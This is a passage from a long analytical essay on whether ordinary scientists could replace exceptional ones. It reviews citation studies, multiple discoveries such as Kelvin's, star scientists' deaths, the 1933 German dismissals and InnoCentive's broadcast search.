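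One of the Coles later changed his mind. In 1985, he and a colleague, Meyer, examined American physicists hired as assistant professors between 1963 and 1975, when hiring rose and then fell. Of those hired from 1963 to 1965, 45% received no citations over 11 years to their papers in the two leading journals studied. But the proportion of physicists whose work was later cited was no lower in larger intakes. Cole and Meyer concluded that scientific progress does depend on how many people enter the field.

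This is an argument for hiring more physicists, but it doesn't mean that ordinary physicists can do what exceptional ones do. If the same small proportion of each intake is exceptional, and nobody can identify those people when they are hired, doubling the intake doubles the number of exceptional physicists.

Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff (2010), in *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?*, ran a much larger test on papers published in 2003 in 6,578 journals. They sorted these papers and the papers they cited into classes by citation count. They reasoned that the most-cited papers should cite work of middling impact as often as other papers do if the Ortega hypothesis is right, and should cite top work more often than other papers do if the Newton hypothesis is right.

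The Newton hypothesis did better in all four broad fields studied. The difference was large in the life and health sciences, smaller in the physical sciences, and smallest in the social sciences, where the database covered only 3% of references. In the most-cited 1% of life-science papers, more than half of the references went to papers also in the top 1%, by Nintil's reading of the chart. The share for life-science papers in general was a little over 20%.

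To check whether authors were simply citing work that was already famous, Bornmann and colleagues repeated the analysis using only references to papers from 2002, which were too new for anyone to know how often they would be cited. The results barely changed. But the researchers acknowledge that the best papers also cited a good deal of middling work, and that nobody knows whether their authors could have written them without it.

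A more basic problem with using this result to settle the dispute is that Bornmann and colleagues compared papers, not people. A highly cited paper may be an ordinary scientist's one great success. As a rough estimate, the values that Sinatra and colleagues fitted for physicists imply that the 1% of physicists with the highest Q write about 14% of the most-cited 1% of papers, the top 10% write about half, and those below the median write about 7%. If this is roughly right, the Newton hypothesis is correct about a broad group of good scientists but not about a handful of giants.

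### Influences that nobody cites

Citations are an incomplete record of what a paper relies on, and MacRoberts and MacRoberts criticised the Coles on these grounds in the 1980s. If a paper builds on ten earlier ones and later authors cite only that paper, the ten get no credit for their part in the later work. Some influences are never cited. Einstein's early papers lacked formal citations, even though Ernst Mach and Max Planck had influenced him. Bornmann and colleagues add that Ortega was writing about experimental science, which depends on technical help that a bibliography doesn't record.

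Nintil replies that citations might be even more unequally distributed if researchers cited all the work they relied on. If every biologist who mentioned PCR, the standard method for copying DNA, also cited the paper that introduced it, an already famous paper would gain many more citations. This is plausible for methods with a well-known origin, but less so for the work of technicians who maintain instruments, or for the many failed experiments from which a laboratory learns what not to try.

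Reference lists also contain many items that hardly mattered to the work, so some recent studies have tried to isolate the sources that did. In *The backbone of science*, Jeong, Marinelli and colleagues (2026) had a language model select these from papers in five fields. It kept about a fifth of the references, and the ranking of authors by citations stayed much the same. This stability is weak evidence that the model found the sources that mattered, so it does not settle whether routine citations inflate the standing of top scientists. Two similar prompts selected rather different references, with an average overlap of between 26% and 35%, and picking references at random often gave a statistically indistinguishable distribution of citations.

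Another of their results counts somewhat against the Newton hypothesis. Highly cited papers were less likely to cite each other when only the selected sources were counted, so part of the pattern that Bornmann and colleagues found may come from references that authors include out of habit. That habit may be growing, since *The Gerontocratization of Science* (2024) reports that the papers that together receive 80% of a year's citations increasingly appear in the same reference lists.

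*PST-Bench* (2024), a collection of papers with annotated sources of inspiration, shows influence spread more evenly. Most of the papers had a single main source, and the top 20% of papers inspired just over 40% of the others. Most sources appear only once in a limited sample, which makes influence look more evenly spread than it is. Even so, these newer tests conflict less with the Ortega hypothesis than the raw citation counts did.

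### Success that breeds success

Early success attracts money, students and credit, which make later success easier. Sociologists call this cumulative advantage, or the Matthew effect. It can produce the same distribution of output as differences in ability. If each year's results raise or lower a scientist's output the following year by some random percentage, the changes compound, and output ends up roughly log-normal even among scientists who started out equal. We therefore can't tell from the shape of the distribution whether Shockley's explanation is right.

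There is good evidence that money accumulates in this way. Nintil describes a Dutch study in which winners of an early-career grant later received about three times as much funding as unsuccessful applicants and were twice as likely to become full professors. Some of the gap arose because the unsuccessful applicants became less likely to apply for other grants. The two groups may also have already differed in ability.

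The effect of status on citations looks smaller. In 2013 the economist Pierre Azoulay and colleagues studied papers that biomedical researchers had published before winning a prestigious appointment from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, because a new title can't improve a paper that is already in print. Papers from the year immediately before the appointment gained about three citations on average, and this advantage shrank over the following decade. Older papers gained nothing. Fame from the Nobel Prize can't explain an earlier finding by the Coles that physicists who were about to win it averaged 62 citations in 1961, while recent winners averaged 42.

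Among the physicists with the most successful papers, yearly output rose almost threefold over a career, as we would expect if success brought students and grants. But Q stayed level, so these resources apparently helped them write more papers without making each paper better. An advantage from the start, such as a doctorate from a rich and famous laboratory, would be much harder to detect, because it would raise the impact of every paper by about the same factor and so be included in Q.

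### Whether somebody else could have done it

Even a perfect record of who did what would not show who else could have done it. If a country had a hundred equally able astronomers and one large telescope, whoever ran the telescope would write most of the important papers, and other astronomers would cite her for decades. Her record would look like that of an exceptional scientist, although any of the other 99 could have produced it. A heavy tail is evidence that output is concentrated, but it is weak evidence of whether ordinary researchers could have produced the same work. Discoveries that several people made independently, and fields that lost their leading scientists, provide more direct evidence.

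The International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students marked out of 42, comes close to measuring ability before anyone has a laboratory, a grant or a reputation. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) linked contestants' scores to their later careers. As noted earlier, they found that each extra point went with 2.6% more mathematics publications and 4.5% more citations. High scorers were also more likely to earn a doctorate and to win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, according to the American Economic Association's *Hidden genius* (2020).

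If those percentages compound, a contestant who scores 20 points more than another can expect about 1.7 times as many publications and 2.4 times as many citations. These are substantial differences for a test people take as teenagers, but they are far smaller than the 54-fold gap in Lotka's table. The comparison probably understates the importance of talent, because everyone in the sample was already among the best young mathematicians in their country, and a single competition measures ability imprecisely. On the other hand, a high score may itself help a career by building confidence or helping the contestant get into a better university. Agarwal and Gaule say in their appendix that they cannot test this directly.

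Early promise may also be a poor predictor of who reaches the very top. Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025) argue that, in fields including science, sport and music, evidence from young and less than world-class performers can't adequately explain recent findings about the world's best. The Fields Medal result suggests that mathematics is at least a partial exception. Mathematicians also need less equipment and money than most scientists, so talent may explain more of the difference between them than between experimental biologists, for example.

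In a 2019 draft, Agarwal and Gaulé credited exceptional teenagers with an "irreplaceable" ability to create new ideas. In the published abstract, they say only that such teenagers are especially capable of advancing knowledge, which is closer to what the data support. Comparing contestants' careers can show that high scorers prove more theorems, but not whether someone else would have proved the same theorems a few years later.

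Agarwal and Gaule also found that contestants from low-income countries went on to produce 34% fewer publications and receive 56% fewer citations than equally talented contestants from rich countries. At 4.5% per point, the citation gap is as large as the one associated with a 19-point difference in test scores. Some people with ordinary publication records, or none, might have been exceptional scientists had they been born elsewhere.

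## Lord Kelvin and discoveries made more than once

When two scientists independently make the same discovery, we know that at least two people were capable of it. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas collected some 150 such cases in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), including calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). *The Psychologist* gives the example of Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan, who both patented incandescent lamps in 1879. A sociologist could argue that somebody else would have produced the lamp if neither had been born.

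Ogburn's explanation was that inventors get their materials and ideas from their culture. According to *Social Change*, an analysis of his theory, he reasoned that culture changes much faster than human biology, so cultural change can't depend on biological change. This may explain why people invented more in 1900 than in 1600, but it doesn't show whether ordinary inventors in 1900 could have replaced the best ones.

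### Merton's definition of genius

The sociologist Robert Merton gave the most direct answer in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961). He called discoveries that several people make independently "multiples" and those that only one person makes "singletons". In a passage quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he proposes that all discoveries are in principle multiples, so singletons need a special explanation. According to the historian John Hedley Brooke, Merton explained singletons as multiples that somebody forestalled. Scientists worry about priority because they know that others are close behind, and the others usually stop once a rival publishes.

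Unpublished discoveries are a good test of this idea because they could not discourage anyone else from working on the same problem. Merton's example was Henry Cavendish, who left much of his work on electricity in his notebooks. Cavendish found the inverse-square law of electric force in the early 1770s, and Coulomb published it in 1785. In 1781 Cavendish found what we now call Ohm's law, which Georg Ohm, then a schoolteacher, published in 1827. Others did make both discoveries, but about 12 years later for the first and 46 years later for the second.

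Some writers concluded from such cases that geniuses are superfluous. Merton set out to replace this view with a broader one, according to the subtitle of a 1961 magazine article he wrote, quoted by Garfield (2004) in *The Unintended and Unanticipated Consequences of Robert K. Merton*. Merton (1963) explains in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that others would eventually repeat all of a genius's discoveries, but that it would take many people to do so. A genius is therefore equivalent to "a considerable array of other scientists of varying degrees of talent".

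### What the Kelvin study counted

Merton's main example was the physicist William Thomson, Lord Kelvin, known for his work on thermodynamics and the absolute temperature scale. Merton and his colleague Elinor Barber examined about 400 of Kelvin's 661 scientific papers and addresses, and found at least 32 discoveries that Kelvin acknowledged someone else had also made independently. In total, 30 other scientists had made them. In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), Merton summarises the result as 30 other men being needed to contribute what Kelvin contributed.

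The 30 scientists who made the same discoveries as Kelvin were not all ordinary researchers, so his case does not show that 30 ordinary researchers can match one exceptional scientist. They included Hermann von Helmholtz, Rudolf Clausius, Henri Poincaré and Lord Rayleigh, who were among the best scientists of the century. Merton also listed less eminent figures, such as the telegraph engineer Cromwell Varley, but he regarded them as talented too. He notes that Galileo, Newton, Faraday, Maxwell, Gauss and most Nobel laureates also took part in multiples. Many multiples therefore show only that one exceptional scientist could replace another.

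The study also leaves out Kelvin's singletons, the discoveries that would be hardest to match. On the other hand, the 30 scientists did much other work, so matching these 32 discoveries took only part of their careers.

A more serious problem is that Merton and Barber counted only people who succeeded. Merton acknowledges that we usually don't know how many others worked on the same problem and failed. Suppose each ordinary physicist had a 1% chance of making any particular one of Kelvin's 32 discoveries, independently of the others. It would take about 69 physicists to have an even chance of making that one, and about 380 to have an even chance of making all 32. If only the first few to succeed published, historians would find far fewer than 380 co-discoverers. The number of physicists needed at the outset could be much larger than 30, and we can't estimate how much larger from the Kelvin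 study.

Merton also thought that 30 scattered people would not fully replace one person who made the same discoveries. Related ideas tend to form a coherent structure sooner when one scientist or group has all of them. Merton's example is Sigmund Freud. Many of Freud's ideas had occurred to others, but he got psychologists to pay attention to them together, which a count of discoveries would not measure.

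### Simonton's chance model

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton argued that multiples look more like the product of chance than of inevitability. In *Independent Discovery in Science and Technology* (1978), he examined how often discoveries had two, three or more independent discoverers. Suppose N researchers each have a small, independent chance p of making a particular discovery within some period. The number who make it then approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean μ = Np, and the chance that exactly k people make it is

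P(k) = e^−μ · μ^k / k!

If the number of people who make each possible discovery follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1, then 37% of possible discoveries are never made, 37% are made by one person, and 26% are made by two or more. We can compare this with Merton's 264 multiples, which the historian Derek de Solla Price had already matched to a Poisson distribution in 1963.

| Independent discoverers | Merton's cases | Expected with a mean of 1 |
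|---|---|---|
| 2 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 or more | 11 | 0.6 |

The fit is good for up to four discoverers, and it counts against the strong claim that discoveries are inevitable. For researchers to make 99% of possible discoveries within the period, the mean would have to be about 4.6, and only about 11% of multiples would have just two discoverers, compared with 68% in Merton's list. If the mean is 1, there is a 37% chance that nobody else makes a given person's discovery in the same period, in which case losing that person would delay it.

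But the missed discoveries may only be delayed. If researchers keep trying at the same rate, the mean over three periods is 3, and only 5% of possible discoveries remain unmade. Adding researchers has the same effect in this model. Doubling their number cuts the share that nobody makes in one period from 37% to 14%, while halving it raises the share to 61%. Merton argued similarly that a funder that supports only one team per problem, to avoid duplication, may turn a nearly certain discovery into an unlikely one. He thought duplication was wasteful for routine problems, but perhaps not for fundamental ones.

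The 37% of possible discoveries that nobody makes is an extrapolation, because Merton's list contains only discoveries with at least two discoverers. Direct estimates of the frequency of multiples suggest a much lower mean. The economist Matt Clancy reviews several in *How common is independent discovery?* and, according to the blog (Roughly) Daily (2025), tentatively concludes that about 2–3% of scientific discoveries are simultaneous and that an invention has perhaps an 8% chance of being reinvented within a decade. With a mean of 1, about 42% of the discoveries that anyone makes should be multiples. If only 2.5% are, the mean is about 0.05, and nobody makes 95% of possible discoveries in the period.

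The true mean probably lies between the two. Lists like Merton's favour famous discoveries, which many people were pursuing and historians have studied closely. Clancy's figures are probably too low as a measure of what others could have done, since many researchers abandon a project when somebody else publishes first.

### Discoveries with no second discoverer

The last row of the table is also a problem for Simonton, because a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1 implies fewer than one case with six or more discoverers, and Merton had 11. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, found the same excess of large multiples in four datasets, including Merton's, a list of 1,434 cases from Simonton, and 880 cases in which teams worked out similar protein structures.

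The obvious explanation is that some discoveries are much easier than others, or attract many more people. This matters a lot for the exchange rate. Suppose half of possible discoveries are easy, with a mean of 1.9 discoverers, and half are hard, with a mean of 0.1, so the average is still 1. Easy discoveries would make up more than 99% of the multiples, but hard ones would make up about a quarter of the singletons. If the sole discoverer of a hard one had never lived, the chance that somebody else would have made it in the same period would be less than 10%.

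A long list of multiples is weak evidence about the discoveries for which an exceptional scientist matters most. If a discovery would have taken another fifty years without her, there is normally no second discoverer to count, because everyone else learns of it from her. Li and colleagues disagree, concluding that the Poisson model is wrong but that Merton was right about inevitability, since breakthroughs tend to come in groups. That seems too strong, because groups of discoverers in one part of science don't show that others would soon have made the discoveries that only one person made elsewhere.

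### When two discoveries are the same

How common multiples are also depends on what counts as one. The survey *Multiple Discovery* (2026) requires discoveries to be both independent and simultaneous, whereas Merton included some that came years apart. Broad descriptions also produce more matches. For example, Edison and Swan both invented "the incandescent lamp", but Swan's early lamps had low electrical resistance and needed thick, expensive copper wires. Edison designed a high-resistance lamp that could run from a central power station, so the two were not interchangeable for lighting a city in 1880.

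The structure of DNA is an even more doubtful case. Li and colleagues count Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling as independent discoverers of the double helix in 1953, alongside James Watson and Francis Crick. Franklin and Gosling's paper gave X-ray evidence for a double helix, but it did not include the pairing of bases, which suggested how DNA copies itself. Watson and Crick had also used Franklin's measurements, so the work was not independent.

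The same researchers' other main example is better. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing separately proved in 1936 that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every statement in formal logic, whether it is provable. But the logician Kurt Gödel had found Church's definition of a mechanical procedure unconvincing and was persuaded by Turing's, so even when two people prove the same theorem, one may do more to settle the matter.

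Co-discoverers are often only partly independent, even when none has seen a rival's results. They tend to read the same papers and use the same new instruments, so their attempts are correlated. A multiple discovery may show that several people could solve a problem once the field was ready, but those people could also have shared blind spots about other problems.

### Looking for pairs in databases

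Simonton's list took a decade of searching by hand, according to Li and colleagues, but researchers have recently begun to find multiples automatically. In 2020 work that Clancy describes, Michaël Bikard searched PubMed, a database of biomedical research, for pairs of papers that later papers often cite together in the same parenthesis, and found 10,927. The papers in a pair tended to have similar text and to appear at about the same time, often back to back in the same journal issue. Clancy warns that it is hard to estimate from these pairs how common multiples are. They are more useful for comparisons, because both teams had roughly the same idea. Comparing the teams' earlier records, for instance, could show how often a researcher near the median independently matches a leading one.

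Li and colleagues applied a broader method to papers published from 1900 to 2020. They used the disruption index, which is high when later authors cite a paper without also citing the work it builds on. They selected 12,564 highly cited papers with high disruption scores, and treated those that shared the same most-cited reference as versions of one breakthrough. As a check, they found that 62% of a larger set of high-scoring papers were in the same field as their most-cited reference, compared with 1.5% expected by chance. But two papers can be in the same field, and even build on the same source, without reporting the same discovery.

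The index also has technical weaknesses. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) points out that one missing citation can move a paper's score from −1 to 1, the full range of the scale. If one co-discoverer cites the other, the index can miss the breakthrough. Bikard's pairs are probably better evidence that two teams made the same discovery, although they come only from biomedicine.

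### General relativity

People who doubt that discoveries are inevitable often point to general relativity, Albert Einstein's theory of gravity. Einstein thought special relativity, his earlier theory of space and time, had been ripe for discovery in 1905, and Poincaré and Hendrik Lorentz had already come close to it. But his collaborator Leopold Infeld recalled that Einstein doubted whether anyone else would have found general relativity yet.

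There are good reasons to treat general relativity as an exception. Einstein worked on it from 1907 to 1915, when few physicists saw a need for a new theory of gravity. The main known discrepancy with Newton's theory was a small shift in Mercury's orbit, 43 arcseconds per century, which astronomers could attribute to unseen matter near the Sun. The mathematics Einstein needed was unfamiliar to most physicists, and he had to learn it with help from his friend Marcel Grossmann.

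The apparent co-discoverer of general relativity is the mathematician David Hilbert, who submitted a paper on the theory on 20 November 1915, five days before Einstein submitted his final equations. But Hilbert had heard Einstein lecture on the subject that summer, and the two corresponded throughout November. In 1997 the historians Leo Corry, Jürgen Renn and John Stachel examined printer's proofs of Hilbert's paper, dated 6 December, and argued that his original version did not contain the final theory. Some people dispute this because part of the proofs is missing. Either way, Hilbert did not start independently, and he was one of the greatest mathematicians of his time.

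Historians on the other side emphasise how much Einstein shared with his contemporaries. *The Genesis of General Relativity* (2007), by Renn and his colleagues, describes the theory as a transformation of existing knowledge in classical physics, to which several people contributed. Max Abraham and Gunnar Nordström were also trying to reconcile gravity with special relativity. Nordström had a consistent theory by 1913, although it predicted Mercury's orbit incorrectly and implied that gravity does not bend light. Without Einstein, physicists might have accepted Nordström's theory for a while and then looked for a better one.

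In the 1950s and 1960s, Suraj Gupta, Robert Kraichnan and Richard Feynman showed another way to reach Einstein's equations, which starts from quantum physics and assumes that a particular kind of massless particle carries gravity. They already knew which equations they were looking for, which makes the route look easier than it would have been. Still, it suggests that physicists would probably have found general relativity eventually without Einstein, perhaps several decades later. It is much less clear whether a thousand more ordinary physicists in 1907 would have shortened that delay, since hardly any physicists at the time chose to work on the problem.

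## What happened when leading scientists died or were dismissed

A field's output after the sudden loss of a leading scientist is better evidence of whether others could do her work than her citation count is. If she was like the astronomer in the earlier example, who happened to run the only large telescope, a colleague takes over and the field carries on much as before, but if she was exceptional, output falls and stays down.

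Economists can use the loss of a scientist to measure her influence only if the loss was unexpected. Scientists often retire or change topic when a line of research is becoming less productive, so a decline after a planned departure might have happened anyway. A scientist who knows she is dying can also prepare successors. Because the output of people and fields rises and falls with age, economists compare the change after a death with the change over the same years among similar scientists or fields that had no such loss.

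### Co-authors after a sudden death

In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) started from a list of 10,349 American life scientists who had unusually large grants, many citations or patents, major prizes, or membership of the National Academy of Sciences. About one life scientist in twenty qualified, so the list includes many who were very good but not exceptional. Between 1979 and 2003, 112 of the listed scientists died suddenly while still doing research, at an average age of 57. The economists followed 5,267 of their co-authors at American medical schools, about 47 for each star. They matched nearly all of these co-authors with a scientist of similar age and publication record whose own star collaborator had lived.

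After a star's death, her co-authors' output fell by about 8%, with each paper weighted by how often other papers cite its journal. Part of the fall occurred because they could no longer start new work with her. When the economists counted only papers written without the star, the fall was about 5%. The decline became statistically clear after three or four years, and output showed no sign of recovering. As a check, the economists gave the comparison scientists invented dates of death and found no fall.

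If 47 co-authors each lose 5% of their output, together they lose as much as two or three of them produce. Replacing the star would take enough ordinary researchers to make up for this loss as well as her own papers.

The breakup of teams explains little of the decline. The average pair had last published together nine years before the star's death, and the closest co-authors, with ten or more joint papers, may have written slightly more with other people afterwards. Losing access to funding doesn't seem to explain the decline either. When a star had recently sat on review panels at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, the star's co-authors saw their output fall no more than other stars' co-authors did.

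Sharing the star's research interests mattered much more. The estimates imply a fall of about 17% for the quarter of co-authors whose topics overlapped most with the star's, compared with 6.5% for the others. Working at the same institution made no measurable difference. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the co-authors had lost a source of ideas that they could not replace. They call the evidence for this circumstantial, and they can't rule out that the loss of some other kinds of help, such as the star's influence with journal editors, contributed to the fall.

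The loss may also have depended on how eminent the star was, though the evidence for this is fairly weak. Co-authors of the most-cited quarter of stars lost about 11% of their output, while co-authors of the rest lost about 3%, which is too little to distinguish from zero. The economists infer that the death of an ordinary co-author would have reduced output much less than a star's death did. That is plausible, but they did not study any such deaths, so we don't know how much of the decline would have followed the loss of an ordinary colleague.

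Most of these co-authors were accomplished scientists themselves. They had published 88 papers on average, and more than a quarter were on the same elite list as the stars. If they could not find an equally good source of ideas, researchers nearer the median would probably have struggled at least as much.

### Outsiders in the dead scientist's field

Co-authors have the most to lose, so their losses may exaggerate the loss to science. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, looked at whole fields instead. They studied 452 star life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, 41% of them suddenly. For each paper a star had led in her last five years, they used a PubMed algorithm to find other papers with similar wording and subject keywords, and treated each such group as a subfield. This produced 3,076 small subfields,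 which they compared with 31,142 belonging to stars who had not died.

After a star scientist died, the number of papers in their subfields by former collaborators fell by 21%, while the number by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, so for every hundred papers, a subfield lost about two by collaborators and gained nearly eight by other people. The net gain was about 5%, but this estimate is imprecise and compatible with no change. Both effects grew over time, and after five years the extra papers by other people fully made up for the collaborators' missing ones.

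These counts leave out the star's own papers, but judging by the study's averages, other scientists roughly replaced those in number. A star worked in about seven subfields, and others published just under four papers a year in each, so a 5% gain comes to about 1.3 extra papers a year. The star had been leading about 1.4 papers a year in the same subfields.

The extra papers were also highly cited. The table shows how non-collaborators' output changed at each citation level, compared with all biomedical papers from the same year.

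| Citation rank | Change in papers by non-collaborators |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

The changes in the bottom three quarters are indistinguishable from zero, so nearly all the growth was in papers of above-average impact. This is fairly strong evidence that a field can keep producing excellent work without its leading figure. But the newcomers wrote different papers from the ones she would have written. They worked on central topics in the subfield, using more recent ideas and citing mostly work from outside it. We can't tell from a count of highly cited papers whether their findings were worth more than hers would have been.

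The newcomers were mostly established scientists who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, and few were the star's direct competitors. They were not necessarily ordinary researchers, since a newcomer to one subfield may be a leading figure in another. Azoulay and colleagues also show that some ordinary researchers later become stars.

The newcomers' total output did not rise, so they were writing papers in the dead scientist's subfields instead of papers elsewhere. Science as a whole can't make up for the loss of many leading scientists by having researchers switch fields, because one field gains researchers only when another loses them.

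### Why outsiders had stayed away

Outsiders could presumably have entered these subfields earlier, and most stars had little direct power to stop them. Only three of the 452 had sat on an NIH funding panel in the five years before they died, and another three had edited journals. The economists think the prospect of challenging a leading figure was enough to put outsiders off. Papers by non-collaborators rose by 13% after the death of a star with above-median citations. The rise after the death of a less-cited star was about 4%, which could be due to chance.

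Surviving collaborators may also have kept outsiders away. The economists found no growth where an unusually large number of an eminent star's collaborators had sat on funding panels. These comparisons show only correlations, and several of the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

If this explanation is right, a field loses a star's ideas when she dies but gains work that her presence had discouraged. Her ideas could therefore have been very valuable even if the net change is near zero.

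Another possible explanation is that some of these stars were past their best. The gains were largest in subfields where the star's own research had been losing momentum before she died. But old age can't be the main reason, because most of the effect came from stars who died relatively young.

The losses among co-authors and the gains in subfields can both be true, because one study followed people and the other followed topics. A biologist who relied on a star for ideas may publish less for the rest of her career, while the topic they shared does well with ideas from other people.

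### The dismissals in Nazi Germany

In 1933 the German government removed many leading scientists at once. A law passed on 7 April expelled Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which employed most professors. Waldinger (2010) reports in *Quality Matters* that German universities had 224 mathematicians with the right to lecture at the start of 1933 and had dismissed 41 of them by the end of 1934, including John von Neumann and Richard Courant. Göttingen, one of the two leading departments, lost ten of its 17, and David Hilbert told the Nazi education minister that there was really no mathematics there any more.

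Between 1925 and 1932, the 41 dismissed mathematicians published on average about twice as many papers a year in leading journals as those who stayed, and received about four times as many citations for them. They made up 18% of the profession but received 47% of its citations. Matching their citations would have taken about 164 additional mathematicians cited at the average rate of those who stayed, and only 183 were left in the country. It would probably have taken even more median mathematicians, since the median is usually well below the average.

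Waldinger used the dismissals to study how much professors matter to their students. He examined the careers of all 690 people who received a doctorate in mathematics from a German university between 1923 and 1938. Some departments lost many of their best professors and others lost none. At the technical university in Aachen, the average quality of the professors rose when three of the seven left, because those three were cited less than the rest. The dismissals therefore changed the quality of teaching for reasons unrelated to which students chose which department.

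A fall of one standard deviation in the professors' average quality reduced a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a leading journal by 13 percentage points, the chance of ever becoming a full professor by 10 points, and lifetime citations by 6.3. The averages for all students were 24%, 19% and 11 citations, so each loss was about half the average. Leading mathematicians evidently contributed a good deal through their students, which a count of their own papers would miss. But the estimates concern the quality of a whole department, so they don't show whether one star does more for students than several good professors.

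Colleagues were much less affected than students. *Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger, 2012) followed physicists, chemists and mathematicians who kept their posts, and found no evidence that they became less productive when their departments lost people, even very good ones. According to an earlier version of the paper, professors did depend strongly on the quality of their co-authors. The American deaths fit this pattern, since they affected scientists who shared the star's research interests but not those who merely shared an institution.

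### How departments lost more than their colleagues did

The dismissals reduced the output of departments as a whole. In *Bombs, brains, and science*, Waldinger (2016) compared their effect with that of the bombing of university facilities in the Second World War. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the reduction persisted in the long run. Losing 10% of its physical capital reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the effect did not last.

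A department that loses its star can lose much of its output even if the remaining researchers stay just as productive. Suppose one of a department's ten mathematicians produces ten units of work a year and the other nine produce one each, for a total of 19. If the government dismisses the star, the total falls to nine, and hiring an ordinary mathematician in her place raises it only to ten. A bombed laboratory is easier to replace, because a new building can be as good as the old one.

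Dismissing stars did much more damage than dismissing other scientists. Waldinger attributes this to the stars' importance in attracting other successful scientists. Suppose the star in the example would have attracted two people, each producing five units a year, to the next two vacant posts. The department would eventually have produced 27 units a year, but without her it fills every post with ordinary mathematicians and produces ten. The loss is 17 units a year, almost twice the loss from replacing the star alone.

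When a department loses a star, it also loses the people the star would have attracted, but the loss to science is smaller because those people still do research somewhere. Many of the dismissed scientists also continued their research, most often in the United States. Moser, Voena and Waldinger, in *German Jewish Emigrés and U.S. Invention*, found that patenting by American inventors rose by 31% in the research fields of émigré chemists, compared with the fields of other German chemists. Like the later arrival of Soviet mathematicians in America, the emigration moved talent between countries without destroying it. The persistent decline of German departments is therefore good evidence that a department needs stars to recruit well, but weaker evidence about how many ordinary researchers could do a star's research.

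The American inventors' gains came mainly from researchers who were new to the émigrés' fields, and those already working in these fields did not become more productive. So the arrival of leading chemists drew people into their fields, while in the American life sciences the death of a leading figure had this effect. A scientist may attract newcomers when she brings a subject to a country where few people work on it, but deter them once she dominates it.

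### Replacing the star or the team

A leading scientist rarely works alone, and her team may be as hard to replace as she is. Mindruta (2024), in *Is scientific discovery driven by great individuals or by great teams?*, describes an attempt to compare the two using 555 inventions that scientists reported to an American university between 1988 and 1999. These reports are legal documents, so they are less likely than papers to name people as a favour. The inventions involved 1,003 scientists, including 248 team leaders. Thirty of these leaders were stars, in the most-cited 5% worldwide.

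The researchers worked out from actual collaborations which leaders and teams suited each other. For each collaboration with a star, their model then replaced either the star or the team with the next-best match and estimated the loss in research impact. The star was harder to replace in 14.3% of cases and the team in 9.5%. In the remaining cases, about three-quarters of the total, neither clearly contributed more.

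These percentages don't show that the star's contribution is surprisingly small, as Mindruta describes it. If a star and her team are both extremely hard to replace, neither dominates, but losing her would still be a great loss. The model also replaces her with the next-best leader, who may be nearly as good. If only two surgeons in a country could do a certain operation, either could replace the other with little loss, but no number of ordinary surgeons could replace both. Estimating an exchange rate would have required replacing the star with a leader near the median.

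The study is more informative about how teams form. Strong leaders tended to work with strong collaborators, which fits Waldinger's explanation for the lasting decline of departments that lost stars. So some of what we credit to a star may be the work of unusually good colleagues, whom an ordinary researcher in her place might not have attracted.

### Money, access and earlier discoveries

When a star scientist dies, other researchers may receive funding that would have gone to her, as well as taking up her topic. The stars in the 2019 study had each received an average of $16.6 million in NIH grants over their careers. After their deaths, the number of grants supporting work in their subfields fell by about 23% for former collaborators and rose by about 12% for everyone else. Some of the rise reflects newcomers bringing their existing funding with them, but new money may also have helped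 them write better papers. A better test of talent would give outsiders the same money and access while the star was still alive.

Both studies of deaths also cover only the life sciences, where most researchers work in small, fairly independent groups. Azoulay and colleagues warn that insiders are more likely to take over in fields that depend on expensive equipment, because they control access to it. Newcomers might find it easier to enter fields where people work alone.

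The most important limitation is that a scientist's discoveries remain available after she dies. The 452 stars died an average of about 33 years after their final degree. In the physics careers described earlier, a scientist's best paper was equally likely to be any one in the sequence of her papers. If the same is true of life scientists, and a full career lasts 45 years at a steady rate of publication, there is roughly a three-in-four chance that a star's best paper was already in print when she died. Her field might therefore do very well after her death even if nobody else would have made that discovery for decades.

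The German mathematicians lost their posts at an average age of 43, with more of their careers ahead of them, but many continued their research abroad. To measure the value of a scientist's whole career, economists would have to compare her field with how it would have developed if she had never worked in it. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang write that they can think of no experiment, natural or otherwise, that would allow this comparison.

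## InnoCentive: company research problems opened to outsiders

After some leading life scientists died, researchers from other fields took up their topics and wrote highly cited papers. Companies can invite outsiders deliberately through broadcast search, which means publishing a problem to a large group of people outside the company and letting anyone submit a solution. The best-studied example is InnoCentive, a website that began in 2001 as a spin-off from the drug company Eli Lilly. Firms use it to offer prizes for solving research problems, most of which their own scientists have failed to solve. Unlike Merton's study of Kelvin, InnoCentive's records include people who tried and failed.

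### How a problem reached outside scientists

*Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) describes how firms posted problems through InnoCentive. A firm's scientists worked with InnoCentive's staff on a two- or three-page statement of the problem, the criteria for a solution, the deadline and the prize. InnoCentive then announced the problem to all its registered users. Anyone with internet access could register and read the full statement after agreeing to terms on confidentiality and ownership.

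Solvers worked separately, without seeing each other's entries or knowing how many people were competing. InnoCentive screened the entries and sent the suitable ones to the firm, whose scientists judged them without knowing who wrote them. The firm could pay one prize, several or none. Winners handed over the rights to their solutions, and the firm gave up any right to use the rejected entries.

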